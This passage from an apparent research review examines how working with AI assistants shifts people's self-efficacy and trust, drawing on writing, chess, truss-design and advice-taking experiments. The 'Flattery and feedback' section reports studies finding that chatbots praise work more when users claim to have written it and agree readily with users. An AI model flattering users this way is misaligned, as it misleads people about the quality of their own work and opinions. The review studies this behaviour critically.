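A follow-up would first need to establish whether self-confidence falls and, if so, whether the time limit, the order of the rounds or the agent causes the drop. Researchers could randomly assign people to four sequences of two rounds: no time limit in either, a limit in the first only, a limit in the second only, or a limit in both. Half the people in each sequence would advise the agent. The other half would have no partner and hear no mention of an AI. They would watch recorded games that paused at the same moments and say, under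 the same time pressure, which way Pac-Man should go next.

Everyone would watch the agent, or a recording, for two minutes before answering any questions. People with the agent would then rate their trust in it from 0 to 100, and everyone would rate how well they expected to play alone and to give advice. They would answer the same questions after each round and once more after a final solo game. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* is a useful model because its participants rated trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100 across several blocks of work. Neither rating changed significantly, so this experiment may not find a divergence. Shajari and colleagues describe *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) as tracking self-confidence during and after work with an AI. In that study, people's confidence drifted towards the confidence the AI displayed, so the Pac-Man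 agent should give no sign of its confidence level.

The researchers would also record solo scores, missed prompts and the quality of each suggestion. They would measure self-esteem a week beforehand, so that the questions didn't remind people of their standards just before the game. They would ask about worry and discomfort immediately after each round, before the self-ratings. Answering these questions may change how people feel, so a random half of the participants should skip them.

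A second experiment could test whether people lose confidence because they fail at the task or because their help isn't useful. Everyone would have unlimited time, so that most people gave good advice. Half would advise a weak agent and see that it scored higher with their help. The rest would advise a strong agent and see that it scored just as well without them. If people lose confidence because they fail, the two groups should stay about equally confident. If they lose it because the result contradicts their belief that they were needed, those with the strong agent should lose more. That group might also lose confidence because the agent outplayed them, so the researchers would need to check whether people felt discomfort that eased once they rated themselves lower.

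Before the final ratings, half of each group could write about a personal quality unrelated to games, such as being a good friend, while the other half write about a favourite place. Steele's version of dissonance theory predicts a smaller loss of confidence among those who write about themselves, because doing so would already have repaired their self-image. Self-efficacy theory predicts no difference, provided both topics affect mood equally, because being a good friend doesn't show that someone is skilled at Pac-Man.

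| Explanation | Who should lose confidence | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure itself | Anyone with a time limit, with or without an agent | Choices get worse under the limit |
| Early failure | People who meet the limit first and miss prompts | Confidence recovers after successes |
| Ordinary learning | People who overrated themselves at the start | Self-ratings move closer to solo scores |
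| Anxiety about AI | People working with the agent | Worry rises before confidence falls |
| Dissonance about being useful | People whose agent didn't need them, even if they advised it well | Discomfort eases once confidence has fallen |
| Memory of the harder round | Nobody, when ratings before and after are compared | People report a loss only when looking back |

Thirty people would be far too few. The first experiment would need 86 people in each of its eight groups, or 688 in total, to detect an effect of typical size fairly reliably. Testing whether the order of the rounds matters more with an agent than without one would require about twice as many people per group, even if order had an effect of that size with an agent and none without one.

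## Writing experiments that track self-efficacy and trust

After playing, the Pac-Man students answered one question about lost confidence, so they had to remember how confident they had felt before. In *Authorship Drift*, Park and colleagues had people rate their self-efficacy and trust repeatedly while they wrote an essay with a chatbot. These ratings are much better evidence of whether self-efficacy and trust diverge, but they are less useful for explaining why.

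### A rating before every prompt

The 302 participants were native English speakers who had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind a chatbot, within the past month. They had up to 30 minutes to write at least 300 words on an essay question from an American exam for advanced high-school students. They could use OpenAI's GPT-4.1 however they liked, in a chat window next to the text editor. Participants whose essays were in the top tenth received double pay.

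Before sending each new prompt, participants rated their self-efficacy and trust on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). For self-efficacy, they rated how confident they were, "at this point", in "your ability to complete this writing task on your own". For trust, they rated how much, at this point, they trusted the LLM "to support you in completing this writing task". The editor and the chat window stayed locked until they answered, and the screen showed their previous ratings. They rated both one last time when they finished.

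Participants had also answered both questions before starting, but those questions were about "academic English writing tasks" and LLMs in general. A person can feel confident in her academic writing but less confident about one essay on an unfamiliar topic, so the different wording may explain part of the first change in ratings. This is a smaller problem than in the Pac-Man experiment because all the later ratings used the same wording.

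Repeatedly asking people whether they could complete the essay alone is also a little odd. A writer with 280 words on the page needs only twenty more, so her confidence should rise as she writes. If it falls, she may be worried about the time, or she may be answering whether she could have written the whole essay alone.

### Average changes and individual changes

Participants sent an average of 4.67 prompts each. With each turn (one prompt and its reply), self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points and trust rose by 0.111. Over a typical session, each changed by about half a point.

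Most people changed less than this might suggest. Park and colleagues calculated that measurement error could explain a difference of up to about two points, so they counted only changes of two points or more.

| | Self-efficacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 171 (56.6%) | 231 (76.5%) |
| Fell | 83 (27.5%) | 3 (1.0%) |
| Fell, then recovered | 33 (10.9%) | 16 (5.3%) |
| Rose | 12 (4.0%) | 47 (15.6%) |
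| Rose, then fell back | 3 (1.0%) | 5 (1.7%) |

They don't report how many people both gained trust and lost self-efficacy. Based on these totals, it could be anywhere from zero to 47, since only 47 people gained trust. So a divergence this large happened in at most about one writer in six, although smaller ones may have been more common. If the two changes were unrelated, we would expect about 13 people (27.5% of 47), or 4% of the sample, to show both.

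The table probably exaggerates how lopsided the changes in self-efficacy were. People in the three largest groups started at about 6 on average, and someone who starts at 6 can fall by five points but rise by only one, which is too small a change to count as a rise. The limits of the scale can't explain the increase in trust, because most people started high on that scale too, yet trust rose for 47 people and fell for only 3.

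### Higher trust, slower loss

Ratings from the same person tend to resemble each other, so ten ratings from one writer are weaker evidence than one rating from each of ten writers. Park and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model. It gives each writer her own starting level and her own rate of change, and estimates the typical rate across all of them. They also let that rate vary with how much people trusted the LLM. Average trust was 6.00, so the estimate works out as:

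change in self-efficacy per turn = −0.115 + 0.038 × (trust − 6.00)

| Trust in the LLM | Change in self-efficacy per turn | Change over five turns |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.077 | −0.39 |
| 6 | −0.115 | −0.58 |
| 5 | −0.153 | −0.77 |
| 4 | −0.191 | −0.96 |

A writer who rates her trust at 4 on the seven-point scale loses self-efficacy about two and a half times as fast as one who rates it at 7. Higher trust goes with a slower loss but never with a gain, because the predicted loss would disappear only at a rating of about 9.

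The people who trusted the LLM most lost confidence slowest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if trust reduced confidence. In a second model, trust grew faster in people with higher self-efficacy, by 0.128 points per turn in people one point above average compared with 0.111 in people with average self-efficacy. This is evidence against the idea that self-doubt makes people trust the machine.

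As the session goes on, writers tend to trust the LLM more and themselves less. This is compatible with the finding that, at any given turn, writers who trust the LLM more tend to have lost less confidence in themselves.

Park and colleagues suggest that trust may act as a buffer. That would fit dissonance theory, in which trust is an excuse for relying on the machine. It would also fit ordinary learning, because someone who already expected excellent paragraphs learns little from seeing one. The researchers didn't measure discomfort or test how well people wrote alone, so we can't tell from the result which explanation is right. Self-efficacy theory makes no clear prediction, because in that theory trust matters only through the work people hand over, which the model leaves out.

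Trust may not buffer self-efficacy. A participant who answers 7 to every question will show complete trust and no loss of self-efficacy, and enough participants like her would produce the same result. The statistical model doesn't separate differences between people from changes within one person. To test whether trust protects confidence, researchers would need to check whether the same writer loses less self-efficacy in turns when she trusts the LLM more than usual.

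### Asking for edits and asking for feedback

Two of the researchers sorted the prompts by what people wanted. About 26% asked the LLM to draft something, 22% to edit, 16% to find information, 13% to suggest ideas and 7% to review what the writer had done. An example of an editing request in Park and colleagues begins "Can you add a bit about my travels to Japan". A reviewing request is more like "This is what I have so far. What do you think?" The writer who asks for a review still has to decide what to change and then change it. (The line between the two isn't perfectly clean, because the researchers also counted requests for guidance on how to improve the text as editing.)

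People whose self-efficacy fell used a larger share of their prompts for editing than people whose self-efficacy stayed stable. They were also more likely to ask for an edit right after asking for a draft or another edit. Among people whose self-efficacy fell, those who later regained it asked for reviews more than those who didn't.

Park and colleagues explain this in much the way Bandura might. A writer who asks for edits makes fewer decisions of her own and gets less evidence that she can make them, whereas one who asks for feedback remains the author. They also suggest that writers compared themselves unfavourably with a machine that produced polished text faster than they could.

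But people chose their own prompts, so doubt may have led them to ask for edits. A writer who has lost confidence in her draft is more likely to ask someone else to fix it, and one who is regaining confidence may feel able to ask for an opinion. In a turn-by-turn analysis, self-efficacy was lower with editing prompts than with requests for ideas, information or reviews. This doesn't show which came first either, because people gave each rating after seeing the reply. The edit could have lowered their self-efficacy, or it could already have been low when they asked.

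The results for drafting don't fit self-efficacy theory well. A machine replaces more of a writer's work when it drafts an essay than when it edits one, so requests for drafts should be most common among people who lost self-efficacy. But the share of prompts asking for drafts didn't differ significantly between the groups. Perhaps writers lose self-efficacy when they compare something they have just written with a better version of it, which they can't do if they ask for a draft from scratch.

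Park and colleagues found that people whose self-efficacy fell also felt less like the author of their essay, and less in control of writing it, than people whose self-efficacy stayed stable. People whose self-efficacy recovered were in between on feeling like the author. The group whose self-efficacy fell had also taken more from the LLM than the stable group, measured both by how many three-word sequences from its replies appeared in the final essay and by how similar the replies and the essay were in meaning.

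Nothing similar happened with trust. People whose trust rose had not copied detectably more than people whose trust was stable, and they felt just as much like authors. This fits self-efficacy theory's claim that confidence depends on what people hand over, not on how much they trust the machine. It also suggests that inferring trust from the amount of copied text would have been misleading in this experiment.

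Participants' own comments could have helped to explain all this. After finishing, they reviewed their conversation with the LLM and wrote a short reason for every rating they had given. Park and colleagues used these comments to look for careless participants, but don't report what people wrote. They acknowledge that their results show how self-efficacy and trust changed, but not why. Searching the comments for words like "embarrassed", "better than mine" or "running out of time" might reveal more about the competing theories than any of the statistical tests can.

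The ratings may also have affected participants. About 77% said the questions hadn't changed how they used the LLM, but 19% found them distracting or said they became more mindful of their choices. People who have to rate themselves and a machine together every few minutes may start comparing the two when they otherwise wouldn't.

### Varying the kind of help

To find out whether editing lowers self-efficacy, researchers have to control what help people get. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-efficacy* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study that did this with Korean undergraduates. One group could use ChatGPT only for ideas, another only for writing and revising sentences, a third for both, and a fourth not at all. Everyone wrote two short argumentative essays, with 30 minutes for each, and rated their self-efficacy from 0 to 100 after each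 essay.

| Help from ChatGPT | People | Average self-efficacy | Change from first essay to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Sentences | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| Both | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |
| None | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |

This table covers only 13 people, so most of it is anecdotal. Judging by the reported spread, the average rise of 11.1 in the ideas group comes from one person who gained about 23 points and another who hardly changed. The low average in the group without AI is mainly due to one student who was used to writing with AI.

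All five people in the sentence group lost self-efficacy. If each person's self-efficacy had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would have moved in the same direction about one time in sixteen, so the result is suggestive but could easily be luck. Most of them had written a complete draft and then given it to ChatGPT to revise. Song and colleagues suggest that students judged their own work against the revised version. *Authorship Drift* found a similar link between editing and loss of self-efficacy, but no such link for drafting by itself.

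Full help was less clearly harmless. The questionnaire included statements such as "I was able to use evidence effectively to support my claims", which a student could agree with even if ChatGPT had found the evidence. Song and colleagues suspect that full help builds confidence in writing with AI but not in writing without it. Several students who received full help said the text didn't sound like them.

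A larger experiment found no significant difference in people's writing self-efficacy after writing with two kinds of AI help. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, randomly assigned 401 people to write about things they were grateful for with one of two versions of an assistant running GPT-4o. One version offered to continue the writer's sentence whenever she paused for about a second. The other waited 20 seconds and then asked a question to think about, such as how a friendship had affected her hobby. The experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, so a large effect is unlikely.

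When people divided ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those who got questions credited themselves with more of it. The groups did not differ significantly on a separate rating of how much the text felt like their own. Among people who got suggested wording, those who accepted more of it felt less in control. So writers may feel that a text is less their own without feeling less able to write.

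This is only weak evidence against the idea that self-efficacy depends on who writes the words, because Bui and colleagues didn't test the kind of help that looked worst in the other two studies. Their assistant finished sentences and never corrected a completed draft, so people seldom saw a better version of their own paragraph. People were also writing to thank their mothers, and most people don't expect to be outdone at that. A fairer test would randomly assign people to get corrected drafts, comments on their drafts, or no AI help. Bui and colleagues didn't have a group without AI.

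### Flattery and feedback

Asking for feedback may help people recover their confidence because chatbots tend to praise what people show them, rather than because it keeps people in control of their work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a newer model than those in the writing experiments above, by comparing its comments on the same poems, arguments and mathematical work when users did or didn't claim to have written them. When one set of comments was more positive, it was usually the set for users who claimed authorship (79.5% of the time for the model in its default state).

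A writer who asks the chatbot "What do you think?" may regain self-efficacy because it tells her that her draft is strong. In Bandura's theory this is persuasion, one of the weaker sources of self-efficacy. Park and colleagues' results don't distinguish recovery through praise from recovery through doing the revision oneself. Rating how positive the LLM's replies were would be a simple first step toward separating the two.

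Praise could also explain why trust went with a slower loss of self-efficacy, because a writer who is complimented may think better of both the chatbot and herself. Naveed and Fain found something like this when 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with versions of the chatbot that differed in how readily they agreed. People trusted the default version more than one instructed to put accuracy before agreement (4.26 against 3.73 out of 5). They also lost confidence in their own opinion less often with the default version (in 3.6% of discussions, compared with 13.9%).

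In this experiment, lower trust went with more frequent losses of confidence, the opposite of confidence dropping as trust rises. Because participants were randomly assigned to versions of the chatbot, its manner probably caused both. The evidence on confidence is somewhat uncertain, though. The overall test for differences between the versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and confidence rose on average across the experiment. Confidence that plastics should be banned is also different from confidence in one's ability to write. In a separate experiment, Naveed and Fain had people revise emails with the chatbot's feedback, but they didn't measure self-efficacy.

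### Comparisons with people who had no AI

*Authorship Drift* had no group that wrote without an LLM, so the fall of 0.115 points per turn may be partly due to writing the essay, time pressure and answering the same questions repeatedly.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) did include such a group. Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed or forbade AI while 211 American undergraduates spent up to 35 minutes learning about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Most of those allowed AI used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. Students without AI raised their rating of their own knowledge from 1.56 to 4.79 out of 10, and access to AI made almost no difference to this (0.02 points). Yet students with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test that everyone took unaided straight afterwards, on which the others averaged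 56.3%.

The students with AI therefore learned more without believing that they had. Those without it gained about 26 points on the test and 3.2 points in their self-rating. At that ratio, another 6.7 points on the test should have raised the self-rating by about 0.8, and an accurate learner would have noticed at least some of that. Self-efficacy theory could explain this as people giving the credit to the aid. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about students whose AI-written emails get a warm reply. They learn that the system writes good emails, but their belief in their own ability doesn't change. On this account, trust rises while self-efficacy stays the same, which is a milder pattern than Park and colleagues found.

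However, Contractor and Reyes asked about knowledge of a topic, not writing ability, and a five-question test is a rough measure of knowledge. Their experiment makes it less likely that using AI for half an hour generally lowers people's opinion of themselves, but a writer could still finish knowing a lot about gene editing and have doubts about her writing.

A week later, all the students wrote another essay without AI, which gives some evidence on whether such doubt would be justified. Students who had used AI mainly to explain things tended to write better essays than those who had never had access, while students who had used it mainly to produce text lost the advantage in essay quality they had in the first session. The students chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In an experiment on reading problems, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent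 Performance* (2026) found that performance fell as soon as the help ended. People who had practised with AI solved 76% of the final problems alone, compared with 89% for people who had practised without it, and they gave up on more.

So a writer who doubts herself after a session with a chatbot may be right, at least for the next few minutes. Most of Park and colleagues' participants also first rated themselves near the top of the scale, and some may have been overconfident. They didn't write an unaided essay before or after the session, so nobody can tell whether their doubt matched their skill.

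## Advice experiments and the explanation by ordinary learning

An essay has no answer key, so it is hard to tell whether a writer's self-doubt is justified. When a machine advises people on questions with correct answers, researchers can compare people's confidence with their accuracy. If their confidence falls only to the level of their accuracy, they may simply be learning how good they are.

### Who runs the plant

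In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. The operators could leave its three controllers on automatic or take over by hand. They rated their trust in the controllers and, separately, their confidence in their own manual control.

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with this plant. In the first, the effect of a fault on operators' trust lasted several trials. In the second, Lee used each operator's trust, self-confidence and individual bias to predict how much they used automatic control. His model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation, depending on the controller. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults, and operators' biases matched their general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators checked the automation more often when they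 distrusted it.

In 1994 Lee and Moray linked operators' reliance on automation to their trust in it minus their confidence in their own skill. Suppose an operator rates her trust in a controller at 6 out of 10 and her own skill at 7. The difference is −1, so she works by hand. If the controller then runs well for a week and her trust rises to 9, the difference is +2 and she switches it on. She would also switch it on if her trust stayed at 6 but she scalded a batch of milk and her self-confidence dropped to 4. A trust-confidence divergence, with trust rising to 8 and self-confidence falling to 6, also gives +2. Personal bias shifts the switching point, so someone who dislikes automation might wait for a difference of +3.

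This rule predicts reliance from the two ratings, but not whether a change in one rating causes a change in the other. The same is true of a simpler threshold model, in which people keep their own answer if their self-confidence is above a certain level and otherwise take the machine's. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports data that show the threshold model's limits. In the study, 121 people read short summaries of company announcements and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall. They then saw an AI's prediction, with a stated accuracy of either 51% or 80%, and gave a final answer. The table shows how often they switched to the AI's prediction when it differed from theirs.

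| | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Above-average self-confidence | 16.0% | 29.8% |
| Below-average self-confidence | 39.8% | 44.9% |

"Average" means the median. If everyone had used a single threshold near the median, the top row would be close to 0% and the bottom row close to 100%. Self-confidence clearly mattered, but the AI's stated accuracy had a significant effect only when people were confident. When they weren't confident, they followed an AI barely more accurate than chance about 40% of the time.

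To explain why ratings diverge, a model has to describe how they change. *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, by Ding, Pan and colleagues, uses a Bayesian approach to model trust and confidence across a series of decisions. In a Bayesian model, people start with a belief and revise it according to how well each possibility explains what they see. The explanation by ordinary learning is based on the same idea.

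### What disagreement can teach

Imagine a birdwatcher who sorts 100 photographs into two similar species, chiffchaffs and willow warblers. She is right 70% of the time, and an app is right 90% of the time. If a photo that fools one of them is no more likely than any other to fool the other, their answers divide up like this:

| | App right | App wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birdwatcher right | 63 | 7 |
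| Birdwatcher wrong | 27 | 3 |

With only two species to choose from, the two of them agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 66 photos. She is right on 63 of those, or 95%. They disagree on the other 34, and she is right on only 7, or 21%. In general, if her accuracy is p and the app's is q, her chance of being right when they disagree is:

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

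If she thought the app was only 70% accurate, a disagreement would leave her 50% confident in hers, since she would have no reason to favour either answer. So trusting the app more lowers her confidence in a disputed answer from 50% to 21%, even if she doesn't feel embarrassed or threatened.

But trusting the app also raises her confidence when it agrees with her, from 84% to 95%. If she is right about both her own accuracy and the app's, her confidence in her first answers still averages 70% over all 100 photos, however accurate the app is. Ordinary learning can therefore explain a drop in confidence on particular answers more easily than an overall drop.

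Her average confidence can fall only if she was wrong about something. Suppose she first thought she was right 85% of the time. With a 90% accurate app, she would expect to disagree on 22 of 100 photos, but she disagrees on 34. The extra disagreements mean that she or the app is worse than she thought. If she is certain of the app's accuracy, she can work out her own without seeing the correct answers. If p is her accuracy and q is the app's, the expected rate of disagreement is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which for q = 0.9 is 0.9 − 0.8p. Setting this equal to 0.34 gives p = 0.70.

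Now suppose she is certain that the app is only 70% accurate. The expected rate of disagreement is then 0.7 − 0.4p, and setting it equal to 0.34 gives p = 0.90. Because she trusts the app less, the same 34 disagreements raise her estimate of her own accuracy from 85% to 90% instead of lowering it to 70%.

In this way, trusting the app can directly make her doubt herself, and that doubt can be mistaken. If she was actually right 90% of the time, trusting the app too much would make her less confident than she should be. A fall in her average confidence could therefore mean that she had been overconfident, that she now overrates the machine, or that something other than learning is involved.

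Real mistakes are rarely independent, because a blurred photo is hard for everyone. In the extreme case, the app is wrong only on photos that she also gets wrong. They disagree on 20 photos, and she is wrong on all of them. Agreement is also weaker evidence that she is right, since she is right on 70 of the 80 photos they agree on, or about 88%.

The learning explanation requires people to believe that the machine is accurate, and on many tasks they seem to start with something like that belief. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports seven experiments on how confident people think others are. In five of them, covering visual judgements and general knowledge, people thought an AI was more confident than a human. The difference was not significant when the task was recognising emotions.

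This belief may be hard to override. PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* describes an experiment in which Rémi Sanchez and colleagues told people that their partner in a perceptual task was either another person or a machine trained to perform as well as a person. People were less confident when they thought their partner was a machine. Anyone who believed the description should have been equally confident with either partner, so people may have doubted that the machine was only as good as a person.

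The explanation often also requires people to be overconfident at the start, and many are. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* cites research by Heck and colleagues on tournament chess players, who remained overconfident despite years of precise, public feedback. Overconfidence leaves room for a correction, but half an hour with an AI may not produce one if years of tournament results don't.

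### Blaming oneself for the machine's mistakes

Chess also provides some of the best evidence that people draw the wrong lessons from working with a machine. In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles. According to the description of their dataset, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*, players chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion, and made a final move. They learned whether it was good, then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. For some players, the AI's suggestions were right 80% of the time at first and 20% later, and for the others the order was reversed.

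According to the summary in Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, players' self-confidence fell when the AI performed badly. Whether they accepted a suggestion depended on their confidence in themselves, not in the AI. Chong and colleagues found that players often blamed themselves for failures and became caught in a vicious cycle. A bad suggestion led to a bad final move, and the negative feedback lowered the player's self-confidence, which made her more likely to accept the next bad suggestion.

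Suppose a player wants to move her knight, but the AI suggests moving the rook. She moves the rook, and it turns out to be a blunder. She knows the AI was wrong, but she doesn't know whether the knight move was good, because the feedback covered only the move she made. If anything, the knight move should look slightly better, since the move she chose instead turned out badly. (In the birdwatcher's two-choice task, the rejected first choice would have to be right.) A player who learned correctly from this would trust the AI less and keep about the same confidence in her own first choices.

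A stronger player would have seen that the rook move was a blunder. A question about how good she is at chess covers judging moves as well as finding them, so a small loss of confidence may be reasonable. Continuing to follow an AI that is wrong four times out of five is much harder to justify, unless her own moves are even worse. People also tend to make the opposite mistake when they work alone, crediting successes to skill and blaming failures on bad luck.

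Self-efficacy theory fits the result better than correct learning does, because failures lower self-efficacy when people attribute them to their own ability. But the players' confidence fell when the machine got worse, which gave them no good reason to trust it more, so the result isn't an example of the divergence.

The same laboratory ran a similar experiment with 100 mechanical engineering students, who had to improve the design of a truss, a framework of bars like those used in bridges. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) covers the first 20 problems, before the AI's accuracy changed. After each problem, the students answered "How good are you at designing trusses?" on a five-point scale that the researchers scored from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good).

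| Average self-confidence | Before starting | Problems 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right 80% of the time | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| AI right 20% of the time | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Self-confidence fell by 0.06 with the good AI and 0.08 with the bad one, or about a quarter to a third of the distance between "neutral" and "bad". The falls were similar even though one AI was four times as accurate as the other, so the difficulty of the task is a more likely cause than the AI. A group of students working alone could have settled this, but the experiment didn't have one.

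The students may also have been correcting an overestimate. They gained five points for each good choice and lost five for each bad one, and their choices before seeing the AI's suggestion totalled −36 on average in one group and −34 in the other, so only about a third of their choices were good. (Chong and colleagues convert these totals to 0.18 and 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, apparently by mistake, since −36 is 0.32 of the way from −100 to 100.) With either conversion, the students' confidence started above their competence and moved towards it. The comparison is rough, because a student who calls herself "neutral" at designing trusses isn't claiming that half of her choices are good.

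Carnegie Mellon University reports that the students' self-confidence then fell when the AI's accuracy changed, whether it got better or worse. This is harder to explain as learning, because someone who was estimating her own ability correctly shouldn't lose confidence in both cases. But confidence was already drifting down in both groups, and some of the later fall may have been a continuation of that drift. The students' confidence in the AI changed when it performed badly but not when it performed well, so students whose AI improved lost confidence in themselves without clearly gaining trust in the AI.

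### Borrowed confidence

People may also pick up a machine's level of confidence, much as members of a group tend to become similarly confident. *As Confidence Aligns* tests whether this effect, called confidence alignment, happens with AI. The researchers gave 270 Americans the same kind of task as in Spitzer and Holstein's experiment, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. For each case, they gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they did this before seeing the AI's answer, so they were rating their own judgement.

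The AI was right on 80% of its cases and displayed an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants were right 64% of the time. The AI gave advice to some of them and worked as an equal partner with others, in which case the more confident answer became the final one. The rest watched the AI decide. Half of the participants in each role learned after every case whether they had been right.

The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's. The gap shrank when the AI joined in (d = −0.42) and stayed smaller than it had been at the start once the AI was gone (d = −0.30). The AI's role made no significant difference, so even people who only watched it were affected. Feedback on their answers weakened the effect. Without feedback, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations while the AI was there and was still 0.41 smaller afterwards. With feedback, it shrank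 by 0.32, and the remaining difference afterwards was not significant.

For most people, this meant becoming more confident, because 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI while working with it. Most of them were already overconfident, and their accuracy didn't improve. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this link had disappeared by the time they started working with the AI.

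Some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. The researchers take this as evidence that the AI wasn't simply making everyone more confident. However, people with extreme scores on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, with or without an AI. The experiment also had no group that worked alone throughout or used an AI that displayed lower confidence. If people grow more confident with practice, and most of them start below the AI's 80.4%, the gap between their confidence and the AI's will shrink even if they ignore it. The researchers acknowledge that the large number of participants who started below the AI's level is a possible confound. A better test would randomly assign people to an AI that displayed 60% or 90% confidence while giving the same answers.

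If confidence alignment is real, it is partly a form of learning. When a well-calibrated AI is 80% sure of its answers, that is some evidence that the task isn't very hard. But the AI's confidence is about its own answers, and people who are right 64% of the time would be overconfident if they adopted it. Alignment also predicts that self-confidence falls only when the machine seems less confident than the person, whereas the pattern to explain is that self-confidence falls in people who trust the machine more.

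*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of improving people's calibration, meaning how well their confidence matches their accuracy, while they made predictions without an AI. Calibration improved when people received feedback on it and when they were asked to consider the opposite answer, although they found the second method more demanding. When people later had an AI's advice, those with better calibration rejected less of its good advice and performed better, but they didn't accept less of its bad advice.

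People who get feedback can also learn the task itself. *The Confidence Equation*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people estimated companies' credit ratings with an AI's advice. As they saw how accurate they and the AI were, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, and overall accuracy improved. People who learn from a machine this way have good reason to be more confident in themselves, even if they also trust the machine more.

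### Why help often raises confidence

In many experiments, people who get help from an AI become more confident, partly because researchers often ask how confident they are in their final answers. Suppose the birdwatcher switches to the app's answer whenever it differs from hers. About 90% of her final answers will then be right, so her confidence in them should rise, while her confidence in the first answers she gave up should drop to 21%. Both changes would be justified, and which one a researcher finds depends on which answers the researcher asks about.

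Several studies measured people's confidence in their final answers. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely rated their confidence 7.7 points higher than students who worked alone. A version that prompted them to reflect raised confidence by 3.9 points. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, people making judgements about matches at the 2024 Olympics were more confident when they had extra information, and slightly more confident when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than an expert. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people's confidence averaged 3.48 when they worked manually and 4.0 when they had a good decision aid and feedback. A good aid without feedback, or a poor aid with or without it, made no significant difference.

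People's ratings can be far too high even as judgements of the final answer. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) reports that people who used AI on logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, performed better but overestimated how well they had done. *The ChatGPT confidence gap* reports that they typically guessed they had 17 of 20 questions right when the real number was about 13. A second experiment, with 452 people, offered payment for accurate self-assessment, and people still overestimated. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged themselves less accurately.

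PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that most people in these experiments pasted the question into the chatbot and accepted its answer. The article suggests that a fluent explanation can make people feel that they understand a problem better than they do. People who paste in a question without answering it first also can't find out that their own answer would have been different, so even a very accurate machine gives them little reason to doubt themselves. The birdwatcher, by contrast, discovered her mistakes because she committed to an answer before comparing it with the app's.

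An AI that is usually wrong can produce an even larger gap between confidence and accuracy. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment with hard trivia questions. When people had an AI's advice, their confidence rose from 30% to 76% and their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. They said "I don't know" only 3% of the time, down from 44%. They trusted the AI, as the learning explanation requires, but this trust raised their confidence because they took the AI's answers as their own.

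None of these results shows that people became more confident in what they could do alone. Research on web searches comes closer. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) cites three studies in which looking up information on the internet inflated people's confidence in their own knowledge. If people forget which facts they knew and which they looked up, using a machine should make them overrate themselves. This should happen less when they can see what the machine contributed, as when it corrects an answer they have already given.

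### Taking advice by choice and by assignment

Colombatto and colleagues also tested how advice affects people's confidence in themselves and in an AI. In their first experiment, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a dinner party. Before and after writing each plan, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in planning the event and in the AI's information about it. They could ask for the AI's advice or ignore it. They asked for it 81% of the time, more often when they were confident in the AI and less often when they were confident in themselves.

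People who declined the advice ended up about 0.19 standard deviations more confident in themselves than people who had started at the same level and requested it. Those who requested it ended up more confident in the AI. This looks like a mild version of the divergence, in which using the AI builds trust while working alone builds self-confidence. But because people chose whether to request advice, those who declined may have been the ones with better ideas for a dinner party.

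In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on the second and third events or to plan them alone. Everyone planned the first and last events alone. The advice raised people's confidence in the AI by about 0.24 standard deviations. The results don't show an average increase in self-confidence, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that the advice raised it too. At an average level of initial confidence, the two groups' self-confidence afterwards was almost identical (p = 0.999).

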